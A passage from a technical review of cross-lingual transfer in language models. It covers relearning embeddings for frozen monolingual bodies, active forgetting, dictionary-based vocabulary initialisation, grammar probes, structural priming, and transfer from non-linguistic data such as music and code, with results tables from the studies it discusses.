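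In PAWS-X, a model must judge whether two sentences made of mostly the same words are paraphrases. The best transferred model was 0.6 points behind joint training on this task, and noise lowered even the English score, from 94.3 to 88.0. MLDoc involves classifying news documents by topic. The mapped static vectors did best on it, probably because a few keywords are enough to identify the topic, so MLDoc reveals little about what the body has learned.

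Artetxe and colleagues built XQuAD because they suspected that a model could solve the existing tests by matching words, and the results support this. With separate position vectors, the Turkish model scored 66.0 percent on XNLI but only 16.2 on XQuAD, and the Hindi model scored 61.1 and 19.3. Each model used the same L2 embeddings for both tests. The embeddings were good enough for judging how two short sentences relate but nearly useless for finding an answer in a paragraph, so the XNLI results alone can't show that the English body was processing Turkish sentences properly.

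The XQuAD scores held up in most other languages. With position vectors and noise, the model reached 68.4 in Spanish, 67.5 in Russian and 61.2 in Arabic. The model is unlikely to have reached these scores by matching keywords.

### What the frozen layers contribute

Artetxe and colleagues conclude that monolingual models learn "some abstractions that generalize across languages". The best argument for this is that a token's embedding is the same in every sentence. The Spanish embeddings can encode that "banco" may mean a bank or a bench, but only the layers above them can use the rest of the sentence to determine which. The model with new embeddings alone scored 61.1 on XQuAD, and all its layers that combined L2 words had learned to do so from English.

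But the L2 embeddings do more than match words to their English equivalents. They were trained for 250,000 steps to work with the English body, and a comparison with static word vectors shows how much this training mattered. The researchers learned static vectors for each language, mapped them all into the English space, and trained an English BERT on top of the mapped vectors. They then swapped in the L2 vectors without any further training. The model did well in English, with 82.4 percent on XNLI and 84.2 on XQuAD, but its averages across languages were only 60.1 and 39.5. Rough alignment with the English vectors was therefore not enough for good transfer. The low averages may be partly due to the static vectors themselves, however, since the researchers suspect that a map between two fixed spaces is too rigid.

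With adapters, the average on XQuAD was 66.8, almost the same as with joint training, but the body then contained layers trained on L2. The fair comparison for an unchanged body is the basic version, which averaged 61.1, six points below joint training. Much of the gain from adapters probably came from correcting poor results in Turkish and Hindi, because the version with noise already averaged 66.3 over the other nine languages.

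In *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters*, Alabi, Mosbach and colleagues (2024) found that an adapted model's predictions develop mostly in the source language, and that the target language becomes prominent only in the last few layers. The adapters also largely preserved the structure of the frozen model's representations. These findings are some evidence that adapters depend on the original body instead of replacing it, which makes the adapter result more relevant to the claim about abstractions. They still don't show that the English layers would have been enough on their own.

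The comparison with joint training is also inexact, because the jointly trained models had 250,000 steps for both languages together, while the transferred models had 250,000 for English and another 250,000 for L2. Nearly every score comes from a single run, so a gap of about a point could easily be noise, but the 22-point gap on XQuAD between the basic version and the mapped static vectors is too large to be noise. Learning separate position vectors sometimes failed altogether for Greek, Thai and Swahili, so for these languages the researchers ran step 2 three times and kept the model that did best on XNLI's development set.

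The experiment also doesn't show why the English body was useful. It has no comparison with a body trained on something other than language, so some of the benefit may come from general properties of trained networks.

### The same method on GPT-2

de Vries and Nissim (2020), in *As Good as New*, applied the second step to an autoregressive model. They froze the body of the smallest English GPT-2, which has twelve layers, and learned Italian and Dutch embeddings from random starting values. The perplexity of the resulting models was 44.2 in Italian and 48.9 in Dutch. GePpeTto, an Italian model that Nissim and other colleagues had trained from scratch with the same architecture, text and vocabulary, had a perplexity of 106.8. Retraining all the layers of the English GPT-2 at once, for a similar length of time, gave much worse results, with 193.2 in Italian and 219.3 in Dutch.

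Most of the new embeddings were close to those of their English counterparts. The token nearest to "clothes" was "vestiti" in Italian and "kleren" in Dutch, both correct. De Vries and Nissim checked 200 random English tokens by hand and judged the nearest token to be a correct match for 85 percent in Italian and 89 percent in Dutch. This is direct evidence that training new embeddings while the rest of the model is frozen can align two vocabularies, even though an autoregressive model predicts each token only from those before it.

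The Italian model also followed some Italian grammar. It wrote "un vocabolo arabo" (literally "a word Arabic"), correctly placing the adjective after the noun, and it put an article before a possessive, which Italian requires but English doesn't allow. Since the body had been trained only on English, the embeddings must have supplied what was specific to Italian, perhaps by marking nouns and adjectives in a way that led the body to predict them in Italian order.

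In one subordinate clause, the Dutch model wrote "dat mensen van mijn generatie zijn zo boos" ("that people of my generation are so angry"), with the verb "zijn" straight after the subject, as in English, instead of at the end of the clause, as Dutch requires. When de Vries and Nissim then trained the whole network, perplexity fell by 9.3 points in Dutch but only 1.7 in Italian, whose sentences usually follow the English order of subject, verb and object. Native speakers also rated the fully trained Dutch model significantly higher than the one with only new embeddings, while the difference in Italian was not significant. The frozen layers apparently lacked some of the grammar needed for Dutch, which fits the finding of Artetxe and colleagues that meaning carried over better than grammar. But two languages are too few to establish the pattern, and de Vries and Nissim didn't test whether a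 task learned in English carried over.

### When random starting values fail

The same procedure worked much less well on the next larger GPT-2, which has 24 layers, than on the small model. Perplexity was 81.2 in Italian and 185.0 in Dutch. De Vries and Nissim then used the 50,000 English tokens that both models share to fit a linear map from the small model's embedding space to the larger one's. They applied this map to the small model's Italian and Dutch embeddings and trained the results a little further, with the body still frozen. Perplexity fell to 42.5 in Italian and 44.7 in Dutch.

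So a good Dutch embedding matrix existed for the larger body, but training from random values did not find it, at least in the time allowed. Poor transfer after a random start is therefore only weak evidence that a body lacks abstractions that fit L2.

This matters for the apparent conflict with Tran (2020), in *From English to Foreign Languages*, who found that random starting values did not work well. Tran gave each L2 token a starting vector that was a weighted average of English ones:

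*e*<sub>L2 token</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *α*<sub>*j*</sub> *e*<sub>English token *j*</sub>

The weights *α*<sub>*j*</sub> add up to 1 and estimate how likely each English token is to be the translation. If "gato" had a weight of 0.9 on "cat" and 0.1 on "kitten", its embedding would start very close to that of "cat". Tran took the weights either from translated sentences or from static word vectors aligned using only words spelled the same in both languages. Tran then trained the entire model, including the body, on equal amounts of English and L2 text.

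The table gives averages over French, Vietnamese, Chinese, Russian, Arabic and Hindi. The parsing score is the percentage of words that the model attaches to the right word with the right grammatical label.

| Model | XNLI | Parsing |
|---|---|---|
| English BERT, L2 embeddings start from aligned vectors | 70.0 | 48.8 |
| English BERT, L2 embeddings start at random | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| both languages from scratch | 60.8 | 30.3 |

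Random starting values lowered XNLI accuracy by about ten points. Accuracy fell more in Arabic (from 68.5 to 50.8 percent) than in French (from 75.2 to 66.9 percent).

Two differences between Tran's experiment and that of Artetxe and colleagues could explain why their results disagree. First, Tran trained for 120,000 updates on a single GPU, while Artetxe and colleagues trained for 250,000 steps on 64 of Google's TPU chips. Second, Tran let the body change while the L2 embeddings were still random. De Vries and Nissim froze the body to avoid this, because meaningless inputs can make it lose what it had learned. Tran's result therefore shows that a random start hurts performance when compute is limited, and it doesn't contradict the finding that embeddings can be learned for a frozen body.

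Tran's results support that finding in one respect. The model with random L2 embeddings did about as well on XNLI as the one trained on both languages from scratch, and seven points better at parsing, although the model trained from scratch had nearly twenty times as many updates. English pretraining had given the body a large head start. But the body continued to learn from L2 text, so this is stronger evidence that English pretraining provides a useful starting point than that the features it produces fit L2 unchanged.

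### How much L2 text the embeddings need

*Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting* (Chen, Marchisio and colleagues, 2023) includes a control in which L2 was English again. They discarded an English model's embeddings, learned new ones for the frozen body from varying amounts of English text, and tested the model on inference between sentences. With plenty of text, accuracy returned to nearly 80 percent. Below 10 million tokens it dropped sharply, eventually to about 35 percent, which is close to chance. Differences between languages can't explain this drop, because both languages were English. The method needs a lot of text to learn so many vectors.

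For real second languages, they limited the training text to 5 million tokens per language. The new embedding matrix had 50,000 × 768 = 38.4 million values, almost eight for every token of that text. Accuracy on XNLI averaged 53.3 percent over 14 languages. They report 66.8 percent for the embeddings of Artetxe and colleagues, which were trained on a full Wikipedia. Most of the gap seems to come from having too little second-language text, although the two experiments also used different models and corpora.

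Chen and colleagues then changed the English pretraining. Every 1,000 updates, they replaced the English embeddings with random values, about 125 times in all. They call this active forgetting. They did not reset the body, so it trained with one new set of embeddings after another. They then followed the four steps of the original method, with no resets in step 2. The table compares this body with a standard one, each given 5 million tokens of L2 text.

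| L2 | XNLI, standard | XNLI, with resets | XQuAD, standard | XQuAD, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 68.0 | 74.0 | 57.7 | 64.6 |
| German | 62.2 | 68.5 | 50.9 | 60.9 |
| Vietnamese | 65.8 | 62.8 | 49.7 | 52.9 |
| Arabic | 41.2 | 59.5 | 22.2 | 38.7 |
| Thai | 35.3 | 59.7 | 15.4 | 38.4 |
| average of all languages tested | 53.3 | 62.7 | 36.1 | 49.0 |

The gains were largest for languages far from English in family, script and word structure. In English itself, the resets lowered the XNLI score by one point. The paper reports an average gain of 60.9 percent on XQuAD, but that is an average of each language's percentage gain, and Turkish, whose score rose from 13.0 to 41.4, dominates it. The average score rose by 36 percent, which is still a large gain.

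Both bodies learned from the same English corpus, so how well a monolingual model transfers depends on its training procedure as well as its language. Chen and colleagues suggest that a standard body relies on shortcuts tied to its particular embeddings, and that the resets force it to learn more abstract computations. A more modest explanation is that the resets could have made the body easier to fit with new embeddings without making its features more general. Faster adaptation was certainly part of the benefit. After 5,000 steps of L2 training, the body with resets averaged 57.8 percent on XNLI, compared with 37.2 percent for the standard one. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the bodies after each had enough L2 text and training time to reach its best embeddings.

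Aggarwal, Sathe and Sitaram (2024), in *Exploring Pretraining via Active Forgetting for Improving Cross Lingual Transfer*, applied the idea to autoregressive models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They pretrained the models on 12 languages, learned embeddings for 14 more with the body frozen, and fine-tuned the models on English instructions. The models with resets did better than the standard ones on six of seven multilingual tasks, but text prediction improved only slightly. In the largest model, perplexity in the 14 added languages was 24.9 with resets and 26.0 without. The experiment supports the training method, but it can't show what a monolingual body contains, because these bodies had learned from 12 languages.

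### Starting from known translations

Like Tran's method, later methods mostly avoid random starting values. *Dictionaries to the Rescue* (Sakajo, Ide and colleagues, 2025) describes several. WECHSEL combines static word vectors with a bilingual dictionary. FOCUS relies on tokens that the old and new vocabularies share, and uses static vectors to place the other tokens relative to them. Trans-Tokenizer matches words through translated sentences, and ZeTT trains a second network to predict embeddings for a new tokenizer.

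Each of these needs resources that a small language may lack, so Sakajo and colleagues used ordinary bilingual dictionaries. They split each entry and its English definition into tokens, used counts to find which tokens tended to correspond, and gave each L2 token the weighted average of its English partners' embeddings. They then deleted the matched tokens from the L2 tokenizer, which made it split the entries into shorter pieces, and repeated this until they could match no more tokens.

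The original English RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, had an F1 of 38.7 on name recognition in Uyghur. With a Uyghur dictionary of only 1,131 entries and some further training on Uyghur text, F1 rose to 64.5. In German it fell from 89.6 to 76.4. These scores don't measure zero-shot transfer, because the researchers trained all the layers on L2 text and then on labelled L2 examples.

A translated vocabulary was not enough by itself. When Sakajo and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.1 a new German vocabulary in this way, its perplexity per word was about 445,000. After brief training on German text, which also adjusted a few of the model's layers, its perplexity was 89. The mapped static vectors in the 2019 experiment failed less badly, but they also show that an embedding has to work with the body of the model as well as match the word's meaning.

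*Adapters for Altering LLM Vocabularies* introduces a method that keeps the model's weights fixed and learns an embedding for each new token as a weighted average of existing embeddings, without a dictionary or outside vectors. Across 11 languages, the adapted model outperformed the original model, Mistral.

Such starting values make it less likely that a failed search for embeddings will be mistaken for a limit in what the monolingual body has learned. But many of them rely on dictionaries, translations or shared spellings, so success with them doesn't show that L2 text alone is enough to connect the new language to the old layers.

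### Tests on large autoregressive models

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenizer-Aware Cross-Lingual Adaptation of Decoder-Only LLMs through Embedding Relearning and Swapping*, applied the method to modern models, mainly Google's Gemma 2. They built three new tokenizers, one each for languages from South East Asia, Africa and the Indian region. They froze the body and trained the new embeddings on 200 billion tokens. Separately, they froze the original embeddings and trained the body to follow instructions in English. Then they put the new embeddings into the instruction-trained body.

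The table shows results for the 27-billion-parameter version. Reading is the percentage of multiple-choice questions about a passage that the model answered correctly. Translation scores how much the model's translation from English overlaps with a reference translation. For the last row, all the weights were trained on the multilingual text before the model was trained on the English instructions.

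| Model | Reading, S.E. Asia | Reading, Africa | Reading, India | Translation, S.E. Asia | Translation, Africa | Translation, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions only | 71.9 | 52.6 | 72.9 | 33.2 | 15.2 | 29.6 |
| new embeddings swapped in | 78.8 | 56.3 | 73.1 | 33.7 | 13.2 | 23.9 |
| + small changes to the body | 79.5 | 60.4 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 25.7 | 40.6 |
| all weights trained | 81.2 | 68.6 | 77.6 | 45.4 | 34.4 | 45.0 |

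New embeddings helped the model understand text in these languages but not write it. Jiang and colleagues point out that a model generating text uses its embeddings both to read and to choose each next word, so an early error affects everything that follows. Errors matter less when the model only has to choose among four answers. Training extra weights inside the body, less than 0.1 percent of the total for each group of languages, fixed most of the problem with writing. As with the adapters of Artetxe and colleagues, the harder task needed some change to the body.

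Freezing the body did protect the model's English. Its score on a collection of English tests was 84.3 before the swap and 83.6 after, compared with 79.5 when all the weights were trained on the multilingual text.

This experiment can't settle what a monolingual model learns, because the original models had already trained on many languages. More than 60 percent of the tokens in each new vocabulary kept their old embeddings, and each of the others started with the average embedding of the pieces the old tokenizer split it into. The training text also included translated sentence pairs. All of this makes it easier to connect the new embeddings to the rest of the model than it was in 2019.

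*In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes training only the embeddings of newly added tokens, on 600 billion tokens of multilingual text, with the rest of the model frozen. The paper reports that the whole model still needed further training to make full use of the new vocabulary.

*Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) suggests which other parts of the model have to change. It compares add-on weights trained for a task in English with weights trained for the same task in another language. On mathematics, adapting only the early layers of the English add-on removed much of the difference between the two, which fits the idea that the model mainly needs a new way to process L2 input. But adapting the middle layers also helped with most of the pairs, while the final layers mattered least. The paper attributes the effect of the middle layers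 to how the model composes meaning, which depends entirely on the frozen body when only the embeddings are new.

The grammar experiment in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* is still the strictest test on autoregressive models. The bodies had learned only one language, and the agreement rule hardly carried over without shared tokens. A model can predict ordinary text well while missing a rule that few sentences depend on, so GPT-2's success with Italian and Dutch doesn't contradict this result. None of these studies repeats all four steps with an autoregressive model pretrained on one language and then tests it on a benchmark like XQuAD.

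## Which knowledge carries over: meaning, grammar or a good starting point?

A model with an English body and new Spanish embeddings can answer questions about Spanish text, but its score doesn't show what the body contributes. The body might supply knowledge of how meanings combine, rules of grammar, or only weights that are easier to build on than random ones. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities by probing, which means testing narrow abilities one at a time. Some probes are small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors while the model stays fixed. Others compare the probabilities the model gives to a correct and an incorrect sentence.

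### Word meaning and grammar with a foreign body

The probing tests existed only in English, so Artetxe and colleagues reversed their embedding swap. They trained a separate model on each of ten other languages, froze its body and trained English embeddings for it. Both stages used 3 million sentences, far fewer than English Wikipedia contains.

Two of their tests concern meaning. In the word-in-context test, a linear classifier uses the model's vectors to predict whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The word-similarity test compares the cosine between the vectors of two words in context with human similarity ratings, and the score is their rank correlation multiplied by 100. The other two tests concern grammar. One word in a sentence is masked, and the model should give the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one. For subject-verb agreement, "laugh" should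 be more probable than "laughs" after "the pilots", and for reflexives, "themselves" should be more probable than "himself" after "the pilots hurt". Guessing scores 50 percent on every test except word similarity.

| Language of the body | Word in context | Word similarity | Agreement | Reflexives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, original embeddings | 59.1 | 45.9 | 86.5 | 79.2 |
| English, new embeddings | 58.2 | 44.3 | 58.2 | 60.2 |
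| French | 62.5 | 39.7 | 64.0 | 60.7 |
| Spanish | 59.6 | 34.1 | 65.7 | 66.6 |
| German | 58.0 | 39.1 | 57.6 | 53.3 |
| Greek | 59.9 | 38.2 | 67.6 | 63.6 |
| Bulgarian | 56.9 | 28.9 | 58.4 | 56.0 |
| Russian | 57.7 | 32.6 | 73.6 | 75.4 |
| Turkish | 58.5 | 42.1 | 59.6 | 69.4 |
| Arabic | 59.7 | 45.5 | 61.2 | 81.6 |
| Vietnamese | 57.8 | 35.3 | 62.1 | 58.4 |
| Chinese | 56.7 | 31.8 | 61.1 | 55.2 |

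On the word-in-context test, the ten models with bodies trained on other languages averaged 58.7 percent, almost the same as the ordinary English model. But the English model scored only nine points above guessing, so the test barely separates good models from poor ones. The gap was much larger on grammar, where the ten models averaged 63.1 percent on agreement and 64.0 on reflexives, compared with 86.5 and 79.2 for the English model. Artetxe and colleagues conclude that syntactic abstractions are harder to transfer than semantic ones.

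The control in the table's second row, an English body with relearned English embeddings, scored 58.2 percent on agreement, lower than nine of the ten foreign bodies. Most of the grammar gap therefore comes from replacing the embeddings rather than from changing the language. On word similarity, new embeddings lowered the English body's score by only 1.6 points, while the foreign bodies averaged 36.7, which is 7.6 points below the control. Compared with the control, a change of language hurt word meaning more than grammar, although the grammar scores were already so close to chance that they had little room to fall.

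*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* also found that an English body, this time from an autoregressive model, failed to apply an agreement rule to English text once every token had a new embedding. The rule works only if a noun's vector encodes singular or plural in the same way as it did when the body was trained, and learning new embeddings by predicting ordinary text may not reproduce that encoding.

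The scores by sentence type suggest that some bodies transferred a simpler rule, matching the verb to the nearest noun. In sentences with nothing between subject and verb, the Greek body chose the right verb 97.5 percent of the time, the Spanish 93.8 and the French 90.0, about as often as the English model (91.2). When a prepositional phrase came between them, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", all three fell to between 52 and 55 percent, while the English model stayed at 89.7. The Russian body did much better, with 79.6 percent. Since Artetxe and colleagues trained each model only once, and the simplest sentence type had only 80 pairs, it is hard to say whether the Russian result was due to Russian grammar or chance.

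### Continuing to train the whole model

Gogoulou, Ekgren and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Monolingual Models*, tested whether a model already trained on another language learns English better than one trained from scratch. They took published BERT models for Swedish, Dutch and Finnish, and two for Arabic that had been trained on different amounts of text. They replaced each model's vocabulary with an English one and reused the old embeddings by frequency rank. In the Swedish model, for example, the fifth most frequent English token started with the vector of the fifth most frequent Swedish token. Matching tokens this way gives the model almost no information about meaning. They then trained all the weights for one pass through English Wikipedia.

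For comparison, they trained an English BERT from random weights on the same text with the same settings. They fine-tuned every model on eight English tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. They also evaluated the models with the word-in-context test and a structural probe, which estimates a sentence's parse tree from the distances between its word vectors. The tree score is the percentage of links between words that the probe identifies correctly.

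| Starting model | Text it had learned from | GLUE average | Tree links | Word in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (random weights) | – | 73.0 | 66.2 | 56.7 |
| Swedish | 18 GB | 77.9 | 67.2 | 61.1 |
| Dutch | 12 GB | 76.1 | 66.6 | 59.5 |
| Finnish | about 48 GB | 76.3 | 67.0 | 61.1 |
| Arabic, smaller corpus | 23 GB | 75.5 | 67.5 | 60.0 |
| Arabic, larger corpus | 77 GB | 77.0 | 65.0 | 59.9 |

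All five transferred models beat the English one on GLUE, by 2.6 to 4.9 points. Similarity to English didn't predict the gain, since Finnish and the larger Arabic model did better than Dutch. When the researchers kept the original vocabulary while training on English, the averages ranged from 68.5 to 74.3. Most of the advantage therefore disappeared when the tokenizer split English words into unsuitable pieces.

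Gogoulou and colleagues say in their abstract that the source language improves both syntactic and semantic knowledge. As they acknowledge in their analysis, their probes support only the semantic claim: the word-in-context scores rose by three to four points, while the tree scores hardly moved. Yet the largest gain on GLUE was on CoLA, in which a model judges whether English sentences are grammatical. The English model scored 25.7 and the transferred models scored 33.3 to 43.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A structural probe is trained on parsed sentences, so it can find information about a tree that the model doesn't use, and two models with equal tree scores may still differ in how well they judge grammar. These results therefore don't settle whether grammar or meaning gained more.

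### Learning a foreign language from the task alone

de Souza, Nogueira and Lotufo (2021), in *On the ability of monolingual models to learn language-agnostic representations*, left out the extra pretraining altogether. They took BERT models for English, German, Portuguese and Vietnamese and fine-tuned each on labelled examples in all four languages, with its original tokenizer and embeddings. The German model, for instance, had to learn English question answering from English questions cut up by a German tokenizer. This isn't zero-shot transfer, because the models trained and were tested in the same language.

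The first four score columns show F1 on question answering, and the last four show accuracy on inference between sentences. Each column uses a different dataset, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Pretraining | QA, English | QA, German | QA, Portuguese | QA, Vietnamese | Inference, English | Inference, German | Inference, Portuguese | Inference, Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
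| none | 21.5 | 13.4 | 27.2 | 13.9 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 70.2 | 54.1 |
| English | 88.3 | 39.3 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 83.9 | 67.7 | 82.6 | 64.2 |
| German | 78.3 | 68.6 | 43.9 | 36.4 | 71.2 | 78.3 | 77.5 | 48.0 |
| Portuguese | 79.3 | 44.3 | 59.3 | 56.0 | 75.6 | 65.1 | 86.6 | 63.2 |
| Vietnamese | 76.0 | 29.6 | 40.0 | 79.5 | 72.1 | 66.6 | 80.6 | 76.3 |

Pretraining in a different language was usually far better than no pretraining. On English question answering, the three models pretrained in other languages scored between 76 and 79, compared with 21.5 for a network that started from random weights. Their scores were close even though German is much more like English than Vietnamese is. De Souza and colleagues take this as a sign that pretraining mostly teaches concepts that aren't specific to any language.

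The other columns fit that conclusion less well. On German questions, the Vietnamese model scored 29.6 and the Portuguese one 44.3, both far below the German model's 68.6. The English dataset is by far the largest of the four (the Portuguese one has only 837 training questions), so the foreign models may have done well there because they had enough examples to learn much of the English they needed during fine-tuning. Pretraining on another language can even make results worse, since the German model got 48.0 percent on Vietnamese inference, six points below the network with no pretraining.

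### What a better starting point could explain

When every weight can change, a better L2 score may come from nonspecific benefits of L1 training, such as weights of a suitable size, or from more training in total. Gogoulou and colleagues' English baseline controls for the English corpus and the training settings, but not for total training. The Swedish model had already trained on 18 GB of text before it began the same pass through the English Wikipedia. An English model trained for as long as both stages together might have closed the gap. Of the two Arabic models, the one trained on over three times as much text did better on GLUE, and languages close to English had no advantage. Both results are consistent with an effect of total training.

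Extra training in another language doesn't always help, however. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025), models trained on recorded speech did worse in L2 if they had first learned another language, even though they had the same 120,000 steps of L2 training as models trained only on L2. A longer first stage reduced the gap but didn't remove it. Speech models must learn sounds as well as words, and sounds may carry over less well.

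De Souza and colleagues tried to rule out that the pretrained models had simply begun with more favourable weights. They fine-tuned the networks without pretraining for up to 30 passes through the data, compared with three for the pretrained models. But longer training doesn't make up for random starting weights, because the network has to learn both the language and the task from the labelled examples alone, and it may overfit them however long it trains. A stronger control would start from a network pretrained on something other than human language, such as music or an artificial grammar.

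Freezing the body supports a stronger claim because the body's features can't have come from later L2 training, but what the body contributes may still be generic. A frozen layer that attends to nearby tokens would be useful for Spanish even if it had learned no English grammar.

*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* deals with both problems for one rule of grammar. For each L1, it compares frozen bodies trained on the same amount of text. The bodies differ only in whether that text included evidence for the rule, namely sentences with another noun between the subject and its verb, or with deeply nested clauses. Both bodies should get the same unspecific benefit from pretraining, so subtracting one score from the other removes that benefit and leaves the effect of the grammatical evidence in L1.

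That effect was very small between real languages. On constructed English sentences, evidence in German raised accuracy by 1.7 points, in Russian by 1.0 and in Japanese by 0.5, compared with 5.5 in English. Even with the evidence, the German, Russian and Japanese bodies scored only 52 to 55 percent, and guessing would score 50. On sentences from natural text, German evidence lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and only English evidence gave a statistically reliable gain. The models were small and each stage used a corpus of 50 million tokens, so larger ones might transfer the rule better. But no experiment with this control has shown substantial transfer of a grammatical rule between two real languages.

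### One construction makes the same construction likelier

Structural priming is another way to look for shared grammar. People who have just heard "The cook shows a hat to the boxer" are more likely to describe the next event with the same construction than to say "shows the boxer a hat". The effect can cross languages in bilingual people, which psychologists take as evidence that the two languages share grammatical representations. *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) applied the test to existing multilingual models, but these models had learned from very different amounts of text in each language.

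Arnett and colleagues therefore trained 16 models of their own, each with 124 million parameters, on English paired with Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek. Every model trained on L1 alone for the first 64,000 steps. For the next 64,000, half of the models trained on an equal mix of both languages and half on L2 alone. Each language served as L1 in some models and as L2 in others.

To measure priming, they compared the probabilities of two English sentences with the same meaning after a given Dutch sentence. If *A* is the version with "to the boxer" and *B* the version with "the boxer a hat", the normalized probability of *A* is

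*P*<sub>norm</sub>(*A* | Dutch sentence) = *P*(*A* | Dutch sentence) / [*P*(*A* | Dutch sentence) + *P*(*B* | Dutch sentence)]

Suppose English sentence *A* is three times as likely as English sentence *B* after a Dutch sentence built like *A*, and the two are equally likely after a Dutch sentence built like *B*. The normalized probability of *A* is then 0.75 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the priming effect is 0.25. Because *A* and *B* describe the same event, the difference can't come from their meaning.

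In the models trained on a mix of languages, a non-English sentence primed English in every experiment. English sentences had a significant priming effect on the other language in one Dutch experiment and the Greek one, but not in the other Dutch experiment or the Spanish one. The stronger effect on English didn't depend on whether a model had learned English first or second. Arnett and colleagues suggest that English relies more on word order than Polish or Greek does, but note that stray English in the other languages' text could also have strengthened the effect.

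Priming was absent before a model had seen any L2 text, but the L1 model may still have had a suitable representation, because it had not yet learned what the L2 words meant. The model trained on English and then Dutch showed stable priming within 600 steps, after only 4.9 million tokens of Dutch. This speed would make sense if the model linked the Dutch construction to one it had already learned from English. But all the weights could change during the Dutch training, and the experiment doesn't show how quickly a model without English would have learned the Dutch construction.

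*Beetle* (Salhan, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of these experiments with a newer architecture and five schedules for introducing English to a Dutch model. The sentences varied between constructions like "the nun's egg" and "the egg of the nun". Priming was significant in nine of ten models and narrowly missed significance in the tenth. It appeared even when English was introduced only after 80 percent of training and made up a tenth of the text.

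### Joint exposure or similar languages

The models that switched completely from L1 to L2 never trained on both languages at the same time, and they lost most of what they had learned about predicting L1 text. All the Dutch and Spanish models still showed priming at the end, though it was weaker than after mixed training. The model that switched from English to Polish also showed priming, but the other Polish and Greek models lost it. A model can therefore learn a construction that two languages share without training on both at once, at least when the languages are similar. For less similar languages, continued training on L1 seems to keep the shared representation from being overwritten.

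That comparison is not perfectly controlled, because L2 made up half of the training text for the models that switched and a quarter for the mixed ones. The same problem affects a result that seems to favour joint exposure. Salhan and colleagues tested models of 15 first languages on BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. With 100 million tokens of training, an equal mix from the start averaged 61.6 percent, and the best of the other schedules averaged 56.3. But English made up 50 percent of the text in the equal mix and 20 percent in the other schedule. The monolingual controls, trained without English, scored 52.9 percent, close to chance, which mostly confirms that a model needs English training data to do well on a test of English grammar.

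*Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the second language, because it adds text in that language to a model's English training data. This did not measurably change the English scores for grammar or meaning in small models trained on as little as 20 million words. Adding Spanish with its words shuffled did not do much harm either, once all the models used the same tokenizer. Any grammar the models shared between the languages therefore did little to improve their English.

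An average like this could hide helpful and harmful effects that cancel out. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, measured the two separately. They trained models on 15 first languages, introduced English at different points, and then continued training on both languages. They tested the models on pairs of English sentences, each preceded by a translation in the model's first language. The translation sometimes moved the model toward the grammatical sentence and sometimes toward the ungrammatical one.

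The later English was introduced, the more closely these effects followed the syntactic distance between L1 and English, which the researchers calculated from features such as word order. Late exposure also weakened the helpful effect, but the harmful effect of distant languages persisted. A better starting point doesn't easily explain this, because it shouldn't make particular grammatical errors more likely when the model has just read an L1 sentence. The results suggest that models apply structures from L1 to English. However, Issam and colleagues trained on both languages after the switch, so the results don't show that the L1 stage alone would have been enough.

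The errors people make in a second language can be a similar clue. Japanese has no articles, for example, and Japanese speakers often leave them out in English. In *Dango*, Matta, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on Japanese text from which they had removed most of the English, then fine-tuned it on synthetic English lessons with explanations in Japanese. Its English was closer in grammar and vocabulary to that of Japanese learners than the English of models pretrained on more English. They interpret this as transfer from Japanese. But a model that has seen little English would make many errors whatever its first language, and they didn't train one with a different first language for comparison.

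Similarity between languages is also hard to separate from shared tokens. Dutch and Spanish share many tokens with English, and Greek shares almost none, so the weaker priming in Greek could come from its alphabet as well as its grammar. In one condition of *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, every L1 shared exactly 1,000 tokens with the English L2. Evidence in L1 then raised accuracy on the constructed sentences by 5.8 points for English, 2.7 for German, 1.6 for Russian and 0.1 for Japanese. Since the number of shared tokens was the same, these differences point to an effect of grammar. But the Japanese text contained less evidence for the rule, because Japanese has very few sentences in which a verb must agree with a distant subject.

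## Would any structured data do as well?

To choose the right form of a verb, a model has to find its subject, which may be several words earlier. Code and music have similar dependencies. A closing bracket in code has to match one that is still open, and a passage of music often repeats a phrase from a few bars before. The skill that carries over between languages may therefore be a general ability to track which parts of a sequence depend on which. If so, a model might also learn it from data that contains no sentences.

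Researchers test this by training a network on non-linguistic data, such as music or strings of brackets, instead of L1. They then freeze the network, train new embeddings for a human language and measure how well the network predicts text in that language. For comparison, they repeat the steps with another human language as L1. If both networks do equally well, the frozen layers of an English model could help with Spanish without containing anything specific to language.

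### Spanish after music, code and brackets

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, ran this test on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and updates a memory after each one. They always used Spanish as L2, kept its vocabulary separate from L1's, and trained each model five times from different starting values. The new Spanish embeddings had 50,000 rows of 300 numbers each.

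The music was 172 hours of classical piano, encoded with a vocabulary of 310 tokens. The code was Java without its comments. In the bracket corpora, each "bracket" was a number that appears twice, first to open and then to close. In the nested corpus, the most recently opened bracket always closes first, as in 5 8 8 5, while pairs in the flat corpus can cross, as in 5 8 5 8. The baseline corpus was made of words drawn at random in proportion to their frequency in Spanish.

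| L1 | Perplexity in Spanish | Share of English's gain | Share of Turkish's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| random words | 493.2 | 0% | 0% |
| piano music | 256.2 | 37% | 46% |
| nested brackets | 171.0 | 60% | 74% |
| flat brackets | 170.3 | 61% | 75% |
| Java code | 139.1 | 72% | 89% |
| Turkish | 118.5 | 81% | 100% |
| Japanese | 108.5 | 86% | 106% |
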